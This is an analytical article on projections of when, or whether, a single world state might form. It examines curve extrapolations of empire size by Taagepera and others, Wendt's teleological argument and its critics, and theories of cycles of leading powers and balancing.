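Taagepera rounded this to 3800 and took it as the date when a single polity would have a 50 percent chance of existing. In the past, N ranged from a tenth of the trend value to ten times the trend value. If it stayed at the lower edge of that range, it would reach 1 around 2560, and if it stayed at the upper edge, around 4990. Taagepera put the earlier date at about 2600 and concluded that a world state was highly unlikely before then, even briefly. A world of two equal powers could appear briefly by 2200 but would not have an even chance of existing until 3400.

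This range of 2,400 years allows for fluctuations around the line but assumes the line itself is right. A small error in the slope would move the projected date a lot because the date is so far beyond the data. The middle of the data is around 500 BCE, when the curve gives an N of about 3,360. The table keeps N at that date fixed and changes the slope by 10 percent in each direction.

| Slope | N in 1995 | Year when N reaches 1 |
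|---|---|---|
| 0.00171 | 47 | 4249 |
| 0.0019 | 29 | 3774 |
| 0.00209 | 18 | 3385 |

The actual N in 1995 was 24, and all three lines are well within the range of past variation. The data therefore give little basis for choosing among them, even though their dates for a world state differ by more than eight centuries.

The starting point matters about as much. N was 9 in 1925, at the height of the British Empire, and applying Taagepera's rate of decline from that figure gives a world state around 3080. Starting from 1995, when N was 24 after decolonisation and the Soviet collapse, gives a date of about 3670, almost six hundred years later.

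The population curve is even less certain. Taagepera's equation is N = 31 e^(−0.0008t), which reaches 1 around the year 4290. It explains 68 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 90 percent for the area curve. He also gives the slope to only one significant figure, so it could be anywhere from 0.00075 to 0.00085, which puts the date between about 4040 and 4580.

The two curves should reach 1 together, since a state that held all the land would also rule all the people. Instead they cross around 3400, when N is about 2. Taagepera considered this close enough, given that the two series start near a million and near a thousand. He then adjusted both curves slightly to make the population number always the square root of the area number. With this change, both curves reach 1 in 3982.

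The year 4616, which the political scientist Gleditsch reports in a review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, is far too precise. The date projected from population moved from 4300 in the 1997 article to 5000 in the 2024 book. These were published only 27 years apart, so most of the change probably came from revised data or methods.

### A curve with a ceiling

An exponential curve for area has an obvious flaw, because it eventually gives an empire larger than the Earth. Taagepera noted in 1978 that an exponential curve through the peaks from 3000 BCE to 100 CE would pass 100 percent of dry land by 2200. He therefore fitted a logistic curve to the peaks in the combined area of the three largest empires, with all 133 Mm² of dry land as the ceiling:

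S = 133 / (1 + 10 e^(−0.0012t))

S is the combined area in Mm². The coefficient 10 is a reconstruction, because the original is illegible in the scanned article. With it, the formula gives 66 Mm² for 1900, which matches the sum of the areas Taagepera lists for Britain (30 Mm²), Russia (22 Mm²) and France (14 Mm²).

On this curve, the three largest empires would together hold about 78 percent of dry land in 3000, close to Taagepera's figure of 75 percent. Their share would pass 90 percent around 3750 and 99 percent around 5750, but the land would still be divided among three empires. The curve gives no date for a single state because a logistic curve never reaches its ceiling.

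The choice of curve thus matters more than any error in measuring the empires. The exponential and the logistic both fit the early peaks reasonably well, but the exponential fills the Earth within two centuries of the present, while the logistic still leaves a fifth of it outside the three largest empires in a thousand years. By 1975 the actual total had fallen to 42 Mm², while the curve gives 69. This does not refute the curve, because Taagepera meant it to mark the upper limit and not the average, but it also means that decades of shrinking empires could not be evidence against it.

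### Why two of the dates are so early

Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the number of polities to fall much faster than it did in his own data. At the earlier pace of one halving every 260 years, 200 polities would take almost 2,000 years to become one, giving a date of about 3950. To reach one by 2300, the number would have had to halve every 42 years from 1978. Instead, it has risen, as about 40 more countries have joined the United Nations since then.

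Naroll based his date on a different assumption, that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up in the foreseeable future. Taagepera remarked that people might have said the same of the British Empire seventy years earlier. The Soviet Union broke up 24 years after Naroll's prediction, and its largest successor is about a quarter smaller. Ruling out decline makes a world state look closer, because the largest state can then only stay the same size or grow.

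In 1978 Taagepera inferred from the logistic curve that the Soviet Union, Canada and China were somewhat more likely to break up than new, larger states were to form. But the three countries' individual growth curves suggested that they would remain stable. Only the Soviet Union has broken up since, which is too little evidence to favour either prediction.

### How much evidence the curves contain

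A curve can easily explain 90 percent of the variation when two quantities both change in one direction over a long period, so that figure is weaker evidence for a trend than it may seem. It also measures how well the curve fits the past, and is little help in judging how far the curve can be extended.

The usual formula for the standard error of a slope depends on the number of independent observations. If a line explains 90 percent of the variation, the standard error is about 4 percent of the slope with sixty such observations, 11 percent with twelve and 19 percent with five. Areas measured every fifty or a hundred years are not independent, because an empire that is unusually large at one date is likely to be unusually large at the next.

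*Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* identifies only five major upward sweeps in the size of polities: the Akkadian and Egyptian, the West Asian and Mediterranean, the Islamic, the Mongol and the modern European. If five thousand years of history provide only five independent observations, Taagepera's date ranges from about 3100 to 4800 within one standard deviation of the slope. On the view that states grew in jumps, there have been only three jumps, and an average slope does not show when the next will come.

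The same study reports that from about 500 BCE to 1500 CE, empires in East Asia and in the West Asian and Mediterranean region grew and declined in the same periods, while South Asia did not follow the pattern. Whatever linked the first two regions, their histories are not independent, so comparing them provides less evidence than two separate tests would.

Forecasts based on records have a further problem, because a record can never fall. Taagepera pointed out that Hart's record-breaking empires had to become larger by definition. *One World Government by 2150*, a satirical post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same method to elections. The number of voters in the largest election ever held has doubled about every 30 years since the sixteenth century, reaching 642 million in India in 2024. Extending the line gives an election around 2150 in which all 9.6 billion people vote. The post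 describes the method as nonsense, although the line fits well. The effective number of polities does not have this problem, since it can rise as well as fall and has risen since 1925.

Extrapolating the area curves is even harder to justify, because their growth rate partly reflects how easily empires could once claim empty land, and almost none is left. Taagepera acknowledged that this was a good reason to doubt whether polities could keep growing at all.

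Measuring by population avoids this objection, because empty land adds almost nothing to a state's population. But the effective number by population rose from about 5 in 100 CE to 15 in 1995, so the trend between those two dates is away from a world state. The date of 4300 depends on concentration that took place before 100 CE.

### The missing mechanism

Taagepera wrote that all such extrapolations would remain highly speculative until someone derived the exponential trend from the mechanisms that produce it, and that no one had yet done so.

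*Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* offers a possible explanation for why the sizes of political units appear roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the same number of units fuse at each step, from villages to chiefdoms to simple states to complex states, sizes rise by the same factor each time. If that number were ten, a complex state would contain a thousand villages.

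The fusion of villages into larger units would produce an exponential trend over time only if each step took about as long as the last, and nothing guarantees that. The largest state grew about fourfold in less than two centuries between Assyria and Persia, but then took more than a thousand years to double under the Caliphate.

### Population pressure instead of time

In 2004 the anthropologist Robert Graber questioned whether a world state was simply a matter of time, and proposed population pressure, the number of people relative to available resources, as the driving force. In his account, growing pressure leads to war, and war to conquest, because polities do not willingly give up their independence.

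The forecast could change completely if it were based on population instead of time. As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of polities falls by a constant percentage for every 1 percent increase in population. Carneiro's estimate of 600,000 polities in 1000 BCE, when the world had about 50 million people, and today's 200 states and 8 billion people imply a fall of about 1.6 percent. The world would then need about 230 billion people to reach a single state. In 2024 the United Nations projected that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If population growth drives the trend, the number of states would probably stop falling then, at around 134.

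Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, compared his theory with the twentieth century. Population pressure apparently increased and there was a great deal of war, yet the average population of a nation grew only modestly. He offered two explanations. Pressure and war may be necessary for larger polities but not sufficient, in which case any further growth will again come by force. Or nations may have begun to unify in a new way, by voluntary federation, when fear of another world war led them to give up some independence and join the League of Nations and then the United Nations.

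For the second explanation, Graber compared voluntary federation with population density at ten-year intervals. Density accounted for 75 percent of the variation in federation, a highly significant result by the usual test, but he had only eleven observations. Density rose throughout the century, so almost anything else that rose over the same period would have correlated with it. The League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war, which explains their timing more simply. The United Nations also has no monopoly on force, so even universal membership would not make it a world state.

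The theory also fits poorly with some evidence on the origins of states. According to *Population Pressure Problems*, population appears to have declined just before states arose in the Valley of Oaxaca and lower Mesopotamia. This counts against population pressure as the trigger in those two places, unless resources shrank even faster than population. It does not show what drove the later growth of empires.

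### What counts as unification

The anthropologist Paul Roscoe raised a more basic objection in the 2004 debate. He argued that a forecast of unification depends on how forecasters define unification, what they count as a polity, and which units they include in the trend, and that they had paid too little attention to these choices. He also argued that people can build power on different kinds of resources, so there are probably different types of global unification rather than a single event.

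The choice of unit affects the arithmetic. The world of the 1990s had nearly 200 states but only 24 effective polities by area. The number of states must halve between seven and eight times to reach one, while the effective number must halve fewer than five times. Forecasters would also get different slopes if they treated the Soviet satellites as part of one polity, or Canada and Australia as independent from 1926, and none of these choices is plainly wrong.

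Roscoe's last point is harder to accommodate because better data would not help. A group of countries could share a currency and depend on one state for their defence while still making their own laws. A curve of land areas would show neither the shared currency nor the military dependence, so it might miss an important kind of unification or give a date for a less important one.

### A direction without a date

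By land area, the world has become far more concentrated over five thousand years, and none of these objections changes that. Even if concentration continues, the plausible dates for a single world state span more than two thousand years. Taagepera and Nemčok consider one highly unlikely much before 3000, but they insist that projections are not predictions. Gleditsch doubts that concentration is continuing. He objects that their book leaves out the norm against conquest, and notes that apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since 1945. He thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

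The lower limit of 2600 or 3000 is also weaker than it sounds. The trend halves the effective number of polities about every 365 years, but the Mongols halved it five times in about a century, from around 1,000 to 30. Going from 24 to 1 would take fewer than five halvings. However, the Mongols mostly faced states much smaller than today's largest, and a conqueror now would have to absorb several states that have nuclear weapons. A curve of past areas does not measure the military and political conditions that would determine whether anyone could do that.

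## Arguments that a world state is inevitable

Extrapolating the growth of political units gives a date for a world state but does not explain why one would form. Wendt (2003) offered an explanation in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. He guessed, with a question mark, that a world state would take 100 to 200 years to form, but his argument did not depend on that estimate. An earlier draft had said within 100 years.

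Wendt's world state could be much looser than an ordinary state. He starts from Weber's definition of a state as having a monopoly on legitimate force, so member states would have to give up the right to decide when to go to war. They could keep their existing borders and their own armies, economies and local politics, and the world state would not need a single leader. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

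### Explaining history by its end

A teleological explanation accounts for a process by the end towards which it moves. Wendt argues that nobody could fully explain an embryo's growth without knowing what an adult looks like, even though the embryo has no plan to become one. Critics often object that such explanations make the future cause the present. Wendt replies that the causes are existing conditions of the system as a whole, such as the lack of any authority above states. He argues that states will change any arrangement that is unstable under those conditions, and keep making changes until they reach one that lasts.

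Wendt names two forces behind these changes. The first is the growing destructiveness of war. States that cannot rely on anyone else for protection have to arm, and each has to match its rivals' weapons or risk defeat. Wendt took much of this from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who treated new technology mainly as coming from outside the state system. Wendt argues that rivalry between states also produces new technology, so anarchy, the absence of a common government, makes itself steadily more dangerous.

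Wendt accepts that danger alone would not produce a world state, for two reasons he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, a state that launches a nuclear attack cannot expect to survive the retaliation, so states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their independence. Second, even if all states would be safer under a common power, they may not trust one another enough to submit to one.

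Wendt argues that the second force, the desire for recognition, overcomes this distrust. He takes the idea from Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights of their own, and they will sometimes die for it. A master can force a slave to acknowledge him, but acknowledgement from someone he considers worthless gives him little satisfaction. Wendt concludes that only recognition between equals satisfies both sides for long. He also argues that states that accept each other's rights come to share rules and begin to think of themselves as a "we".

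### The five stages

Wendt divides the path to a world state into five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does or does not last, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | no limits on what they may do to each other | conquered peoples try to break away, and evenly matched enemies wear each other out |
| Society of states | each other's sovereignty, though limited wars remain legitimate | wars become more costly, and citizens resist dying in them |
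| World society | peaceful settlement of disputes | nobody has a duty to help a state that comes under attack |
| Collective security | a duty to defend any member | a member can leave and rearm, or stop recognising the others |
| World state | a common authority over the use of force | it can enforce recognition, and equal members have little reason to leave |

States could skip stages or return to earlier ones. Wendt argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would either have broken up the empire, restoring anarchy, or won equal rights within it, creating a stable world state.

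The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest, because the great powers have the most to lose. Wendt expects small states to keep demanding rights that no great power can revoke, and to become more threatening as destructive weapons spread. Small states might also federate into new great powers. Existing great powers would eventually find it safer to bind themselves to a common law. But they could also respond by keeping the weapons from spreading. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers since Wendt wrote, and that has not made the others reconsider their sovereignty.

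### Why the last stage has to last

Wendt can treat the date as unimportant because the argument works even if progress is very slow, provided that a world state never ends once it has formed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one forming is 10 percent each century. The chance that none has formed is then about 35 percent after a thousand years and about half a percent after five thousand.

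The result changes if a world state can collapse. At the rate Ciliberti found for past empires, about 28 percent a century, the world would spend only about a quarter of its time under a world state:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.28) ≈ 0.26

The conclusion also changes if something else could end the process for good. If a catastrophe that permanently destroyed organised states had a 5 percent chance of happening each century, the chance of a world state forming first would be two in three.

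Wendt therefore has to explain why a world state would not break up. It could stop secession by force, but he concedes that force has not saved every existing state and that recognition has to be freely given. Equal recognition would remove the main motive for leaving. But in his theory a group forms its identity partly by dealing with outsiders, and a world state would have none. He answers that its own members would recognise it, and that it could define itself against the age of wars that came before, much as Germany defines itself against the Nazi state.

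The German comparison is not very reassuring, because Germany also has neighbours, and because nobody would remember the wars a few centuries into a world state. Wendt claims only that nothing within a world state would necessarily destroy it, not that it would survive every shock. On that reading, "inevitable" means that a world state will eventually form, though it may not last.

### Shannon's objection

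Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debated whether the theory leaves people any real choice. Wendt had helped found constructivism, a school of international relations that emphasises how states' identities and ideas shape their behaviour. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon argued that a constructivist can call a world state possible but not inevitable, since people can change their political structures and history can move backward as well as forward. Shannon thought that Wendt, by treating the outcome as fixed, drew attention away from the conditions that would make a world state possible.

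In the original article, Wendt had already answered that many paths lead to a world state and that people choose among them. Their choices affect how long it takes and how many wars they fight on the way. In his reply to Shannon, Wendt adds that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, gives them hope, and supports the belief that groups as well as individuals can decide their own fate.

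Wendt's reply answers only part of Shannon's objection. It explains how people could choose the way they reach a world state, but Shannon's concern is whether they can choose the outcome itself. The last point in the reply even seems to support Shannon's objection, because a group that can decide its own fate could decide against a world state.

A related objection, in an article on E-International Relations, is that politics is path-dependent, meaning that early choices make some later ones much easier and others much harder. If so, the system might settle into any of several arrangements, depending on the order of events. Biologists know what an embryo will become because they have watched many others develop, but there is only one world system, and Wendt admits that nobody has seen its final form.

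Wendt offers Carneiro's estimate of the long fall in the number of polities as evidence of a trend towards a world state. But *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015) also counts the increase in states since 1945 as evidence for the theory. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, the number of states cannot be used to test it. Wendt also pointed to European integration and to governments increasingly asking the United Nations to authorise the use of force. Britain has since left the European Union, and Russia has invaded Ukraine and vetoed the Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Wendt allows for steps backward and sets no time limit, so these events do not refute his theory, but they remove much of the support he claimed for it.

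### Recognition through independence

A group that wants recognition can often get it by leaving a larger state. Independence gives the group a seat at the United Nations and removes the risk that a larger group in the same state will outvote it. Wendt replies that peoples have to win recognition of their differences before they can freely join a larger political unit, so nationalism is a step toward a world state.

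Some cases fit Wendt's argument. Czechs and Slovaks divided their country in 1993, and both new states joined the European Union in 2004. The Baltic states left the Soviet Union in 1991 and also joined the EU in 2004. But all five states kept control of their armed forces, the one power that Wendt's world state would have to take over.

Full mergers of recognised states have been rare. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and separated in 1961. Tanganyika and Zanzibar have remained together as Tanzania since 1964. East and West Germany united in 1990, but most Germans already considered themselves one people, so the case is weak evidence about whether different peoples would unite.

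Governments may also want to be recognized as independent states. In 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration on international law that stressed sovereign equality and opposed interference in other states' affairs. Both accepted common rules but wanted those rules to protect their independence. Mutual recognition might therefore produce a society of states without leading to a world state.

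By 2015 Wendt had added a moral argument for going further. Liberal democracies hold that everyone has the same basic rights and that those who use power should answer to the people it affects. Yet a democratic state can kill foreigners in war without answering to them. Wendt thinks that citizens of democracies, even in the United States, will find this harder to justify over time and will eventually choose liberal principles over national independence.

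This makes the theory more plausible for democracies but less general. In 2003 he left open whether states had to be democratic for the process to work, but the moral argument depends on liberal democracy having already spread across the world. According to the V-Dem Institute, a research group that rates political systems, about 72 percent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024.

Wendt's critics also doubt that recognition explains as much as he claims. Wendt describes al-Qaeda's campaign as partly a struggle for recognition. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, a response to Wendt's talk, objects that this explains away Islamists' stated arguments against democracy and modern life. If they want everyone to live under God's law, equal standing in a secular world state would not satisfy them.

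### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence is a problem for any theory in which dangerous weapons lead states to merge. If war between great powers becomes so destructive that they stop fighting, they also lose their most pressing reason to merge. Since 1945, nuclear powers have fought each other only in limited clashes, such as those between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025, and none has given up its sovereignty as a result.

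The defence of Wendt is that deterrence has to work every time. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay on the revival of the idea among scholars, quotes the novelist Martin Amis's complaint that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan". How long it is likely to last depends on the annual risk of nuclear war, which nobody knows. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for two centuries would be 13 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 82 percent. Deterrence could therefore easily outlast the period in which Wendt expects a world state, or fail well before the end of it.

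Even a nuclear war might not bring a world state closer. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could push countries to unite. But a general nuclear war might leave no governments able to do so. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and other prominent Americans called for an immediate world state, but the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946 and the movement soon faded. Around 1960 the political thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to get the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to one.

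### Three other routes

Carneiro reached a similar conclusion without appealing to recognition. In his 1978 paper, he borrowed the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, which states that two species that depend on the same resources in the same place cannot coexist indefinitely. He argued that polities compete for land and people, so the stronger absorb the weaker until one remains. His argument requires that conquest remain possible and that conquerors can keep what they take.

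Both conditions have become harder to meet. Conquest has been much rarer since 1945, and several of the remaining competitors have nuclear weapons. The ecological principle also has an exception, since species can coexist by living on different resources. A small state that lives by trade or finance may not need what its larger neighbours need, but this would not protect it from a neighbour that wanted its territory.

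Carneiro recognized that conquerors can easily lose control of the people they conquer. In his 2005 lecture he described Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, whose paramount chief let the chiefs he defeated stay in office. By about 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa recruited visiting Spaniards to help subdue him again. Powhatan later reduced this problem in Virginia by replacing such chiefs with his own relatives. A world conqueror would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

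Carneiro also maintained that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, which, if true, would rule out the peaceful unification Wendt expects. But conquest would not produce a lasting world state either if Wendt is right that conquered peoples eventually break away. Carneiro's "never" is too strong, since Tanganyika and Zanzibar merged by agreement, but voluntary mergers have been too few to account for much of the long-term trend.

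The journalist Robert Wright emphasised cooperation in his 2000 book *Nonzero*. The title refers to games in which both sides can gain, unlike zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A farmer with spare grain and a fisherman with spare fish are both better off if they trade. New ways of travelling and communicating let people trade over longer distances, but traders also need protection from cheats and thieves, so government has tended to expand along with exchange. Wright expected shared problems such as terrorism and environmental damage to extend government to the whole world. He did not think this was certain, and compared it to a poppy seed, whose destiny is to become a poppy even though some seeds are eaten.

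Wright's argument leads to a world state only if the gains from cooperation require a common government, and often they do not. The Universal Postal Union has let people send letters between countries since the 1870s without any authority controlling its members' armies. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, open trade even makes small states more viable. Wright's evidence therefore supports the growth of international institutions better than it supports a monopoly of force, and he mostly wrote of loose global governance.

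Deudney bases his argument on fear, but he does not claim that a world government is inevitable or that it must be a centralised state. He compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states today to eggs, because missiles can now shatter them in a single attack. In his view, the area over which people need a common government has always grown with the reach and destructiveness of weapons, and it now covers the planet. His argument also assumes that governments will recognise the danger and act on it before a nuclear war. As *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains, he accepts that they may not.

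In his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, Deudney proposes a small, decentralised world republic modelled on the early United States, whose founders tried to restrain power by dividing it. He argues that people have reason to fear violence both from anarchy and from a government that is too powerful, and that a centralised world state would replace the first danger with the second. In his republic, states would restrain one another, above all in their control of nuclear weapons, but keep most other powers. Whether this would count as a world state depends on how much force its members could still use on their own authority.

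### Kant and Waltz

Kant also feared an overly powerful government. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even a world of separate states in a state of war was better than one in which a single power had absorbed the rest. In a passage that Burns quotes, he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that eventually falls into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of republics, although in a 1784 essay he had seemed more open to giving it enforcement powers.

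*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives three reasons such a despotism would be hard to escape: no foreign power could defeat it, rebels could get no help from abroad, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Deudney answers that governments often justify repression, conscription and heavy taxes by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have. But if Turchin is right that outside threats hold large societies together, the lack of enemies would also weaken people's loyalty to a world government, and its leaders might then use repression to prevent a break-up.

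Wendt replies to Kant that a despotic world state would not last because it would deny its subjects equal recognition. He may be right, but past empires that denied it survived for centuries, and Kant himself expected the despotism to collapse. Wendt also cites India as proof that more than a billion people speaking many languages can govern themselves democratically. Burns answers that technology can spread communication without creating a community. This applies less well to India, whose national movement built a community among speakers of many languages, though it did so in opposition to British rule.

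Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of why anarchy persists, used an argument with the same structure as Wendt's but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states without a protector must look after their own survival. When one becomes too powerful, the others build up their forces or form alliances against it, and states that fail to do so lose out to their competitors. A balance of power can therefore emerge even if no state wants one. Waltz also warned that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, since each would fear that others might control the government.

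Balancing, in which states ally against a power that threatens to dominate them, makes unification harder but does not rule it out. European coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler from dominating the continent. In ancient China, however, Qin conquered all its rivals even though they repeatedly formed alliances against it.

Wendt argues that anyone who rejects the prediction of a world state has to explain why consolidation would stop earlier, perhaps at two states that balance each other forever. He finds this implausible. But two nuclear powers that could destroy each other would have strong reasons to stop consolidating. The Cold War is the closest the world has come to that arrangement, and it ended when the Soviet Union broke apart.

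## Cycles of leading powers as an alternative to unification

The breakup of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any rival, but the United States did not absorb the other states. Several schools of thought see this as part of the normal pattern of the last five centuries, in which one state leads for a time, then declines and gives way to another, while the system of separate states survives. On this view, even a very powerful state is probably a temporary leader rather than an early world state.

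### Why leading powers rise and fall

The political scientist George Modelski argued that since about 1500 one "world power" after another has kept order for roughly a century at a time. Joshua Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* (1988) describes four phases in each cycle. A global war produces a new leader, which then sets up an international order. Other states come to doubt its legitimacy, and power spreads among competitors until another global war begins.

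Sea power is central to this theory because a navy can reach other continents and control trade routes. New industries pay for the navy. *Long Cycles and World-Systems* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2017) reports that each cycle contains two Kondratieff waves, or economic waves of 40 to 60 years, in the version Modelski developed with William Thompson. The leader declines as competitors catch up in the new industries, and it also has to pay for past victories. Karen Rasler and Thompson found that the winners of global wars could borrow cheaply enough to defeat countries with more people and larger economies, but each victory left them with a larger permanent debt.

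In Modelski's account, the state that tries to dominate continental Europe never becomes the next leader. Coalitions defeated Spain, France and Germany, and each time leadership went to a sea power on the winning side.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin explained the cycle in terms of costs and benefits. A state expands as long as it expects to gain more than it spends. Early conquests bring in land and taxes, but later ones bring in less, and the state has more to defend. Meanwhile, its military and economic techniques spread to states that did not have to develop them. Its relative power falls, although the international order still reflects its former strength. In the past, a major war usually resolved this mismatch.

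Leadership is also costly because the leader pays for things that benefit everyone. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open world economy needs one state to keep its markets open and support the monetary system, even when others contribute little. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the 1930s depression on the lack of such a state, since Britain could no longer lead and the United States was not yet willing to. The political scientist Timothy McKeown suggested instead that trade opens when the world is prosperous and closes during depressions, whether or not one state leads.

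The historian Paul Kennedy's idea of "imperial overstretch" is simpler and involves no fixed period. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), he argued that great powers take on more military commitments than their economies can support, and that the spending then slows their growth further. Spain, which declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647, fits his argument well. The Soviet Union does too, although many readers in 1987 took the book mainly as a warning about the United States.

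### Why capital benefits from rival states

These theories explain why a leader declines, but not what stops it from conquering its rivals while it is strong. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein offered an answer in world-systems theory, which he developed in the 1970s. He described a single capitalist world economy divided among many states. Businesses benefit from the division because they can move their money away from a government that taxes or restricts them too heavily, which they could not do under a world empire.

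Wallerstein used "hegemony" only for periods when one state's businesses lead in production, commerce and finance at the same time. They can then outsell rivals even in the rivals' home markets, so the state has little to gain from conquering those countries. The businesses lose their lead in production first, because rivals copy their methods and wages at home rise. They then lose their leads in commerce and finance.

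Giovanni Arrighi, another world-systems theorist, emphasised the last stage. As profits from trade and production fall, investors in the leading state turn to finance. Some of their money helps build up the next leader, as when Dutch investors lent to Britain and British investors later put money into American railways. Rival governments have to compete for this capital, which gives its owners bargaining power over all of them.

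Capitalists benefit from having many states, but this does not show that they kept the states separate. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2010) suggests how they might have done so. The Dutch Republic and Britain were the most capitalist of the great powers, and they relied on trade, finance and distant colonies instead of tribute from conquered neighbours. They therefore had both the motive and the money to organise coalitions against would-be conquerors such as Napoleon. But Russia, one of the least capitalist great powers, did much of the fighting on land against both Napoleon and Hitler, so capitalism can explain at most part of why the states stayed separate.

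### Disagreements over the list

| Theorist | Leading powers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Modelski | Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain twice, the United States | from 1517, 1609, 1713, 1815 and 1945 |
| Wallerstein | the Netherlands, Britain, the United States | 1625–72, 1815–73, 1945–67 |
| Arrighi | Genoa allied with Spain and Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States | overlapping cycles starting in the 15th, late 16th, mid-18th and late 19th centuries |
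| Kindleberger | Britain, the United States | 1815–1913, after 1945 |
| Gilpin | Britain, the United States | 19th century, after 1945 |
| Kennedy | no single sequence | great powers since 1500 |

All the theorists who list leading powers agree on Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, but they disagree about almost everything earlier. Modelski counts Portugal as the first leader because of its navy and its Asian trade. Wallerstein at first chose the Habsburgs, then dropped them and began with the Dutch. Modelski also gives Britain a separate cycle in the eighteenth century, a period Wallerstein treats as one of rivalry between Britain and France.

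Goldstein traces much of the disagreement to the kind of war each theorist considers decisive. Wallerstein looks at land wars, so he dates the start of Dutch hegemony to the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Modelski looks at naval wars, so he thinks the Dutch had already won by 1609.

The lists also differ in how often one power leads. Wallerstein's three periods add up to 127 years, little more than a third of the time between 1625 and 1967. In his account, hegemony rarely interrupts the rivalry among great powers.

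### Too few cycles to establish a period

Modelski's global wars began in 1494, 1579, 1688, 1792 and 1914. The gaps between them, of 85, 109, 104 and 122 years, look fairly regular, but four gaps are too few to give a useful forecast. If they are a random sample from a normal distribution, the next global war has a 95 percent chance of starting between about 1964 and 2074, and more than half of that range has already passed.

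The regularity also depends on which wars count. Wallerstein counts only three world wars, with gaps of 174 and 122 years between their starting dates. The political scientist Jack Levy used his own criteria and found ten general wars, beginning with the Anglo-Spanish and Dutch conflict of 1585. The gaps between those range from 13 to 122 years, with no sign of a fixed period, though the list is long enough that someone who expects a war every century can find one.

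A good mechanism could make up for having so few cases, but nobody has found one that could produce a hundred-year cycle. Goldstein objected that Modelski never explained why a cycle should contain two economic waves instead of one or three. Another possible mechanism is that a great war makes people unwilling to fight until a new generation has grown up, but Levy and Clifton Morgan tested this on wars between great powers and found no evidence for it.

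The evidence that leading powers decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decline on a schedule. Without a schedule, the history of past leaders cannot show when the next one will take over, or whether there will be one.

### A test of balancing outside Europe

All these cycles took place in a system centred on Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. Waltz claimed that this was a general rule and that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007) tested the claim on other systems of states. The eight case studies in the project's book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome in two studies, India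 before 232 BCE, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

Kaufman and colleagues defined hegemony as one political unit's effective control over another's foreign policy. They classed a system as hierarchical if one unit dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if some members remained independent. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system, so a state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy was not balancing. They also counted internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength or copies the leading state's methods.

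Kaufman et al. looked at outcomes and behaviour separately, since states might try to balance and still fail. In their cases, the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". They also checked the claim against a larger dataset covering most of known international history. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a reader's blog note on the book, reports that balancing played a role only about half the time.

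Balancing often fails because each threatened state would rather have another do the fighting. States may also disagree about which power is the most dangerous, and an alliance against the old hegemon can help a new one rise. A skilful conqueror further weakens opposition by offering some states a share of the gains. In ancient China, Qin used such tactics against its rivals' alliances. Powerful people inside a threatened state often resist reforms that would strengthen it, because those reforms would hurt them. Further conquest becomes easier when the conqueror can govern new land well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it.

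These findings refute the claim that balancing always prevents one power from dominating. In a 2009 review of recent books on the subject, which he summarised that year in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded that the evidence contradicted strong versions of balance-of-power theory. He thought it might be consistent with a weaker version, in which states tend to balance but do not necessarily produce a balance of power.

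The findings are less informative about how often states unified. Under the Ming dynasty, China dominated East Asia, but Korea had its own king and government throughout. Rome controlled most of its system but still had Parthia as a neighbour. The eight cases also include several of the most successful conquerors in history, so they may make domination look more common than it was.

According to the study, new powers from outside a system have often helped to restore its balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. The system of states now covers the whole Earth, so no outside power can enter it. A state that came close to world domination would face only existing rivals, although some of them have nuclear weapons.

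### Are the leading powers growing?

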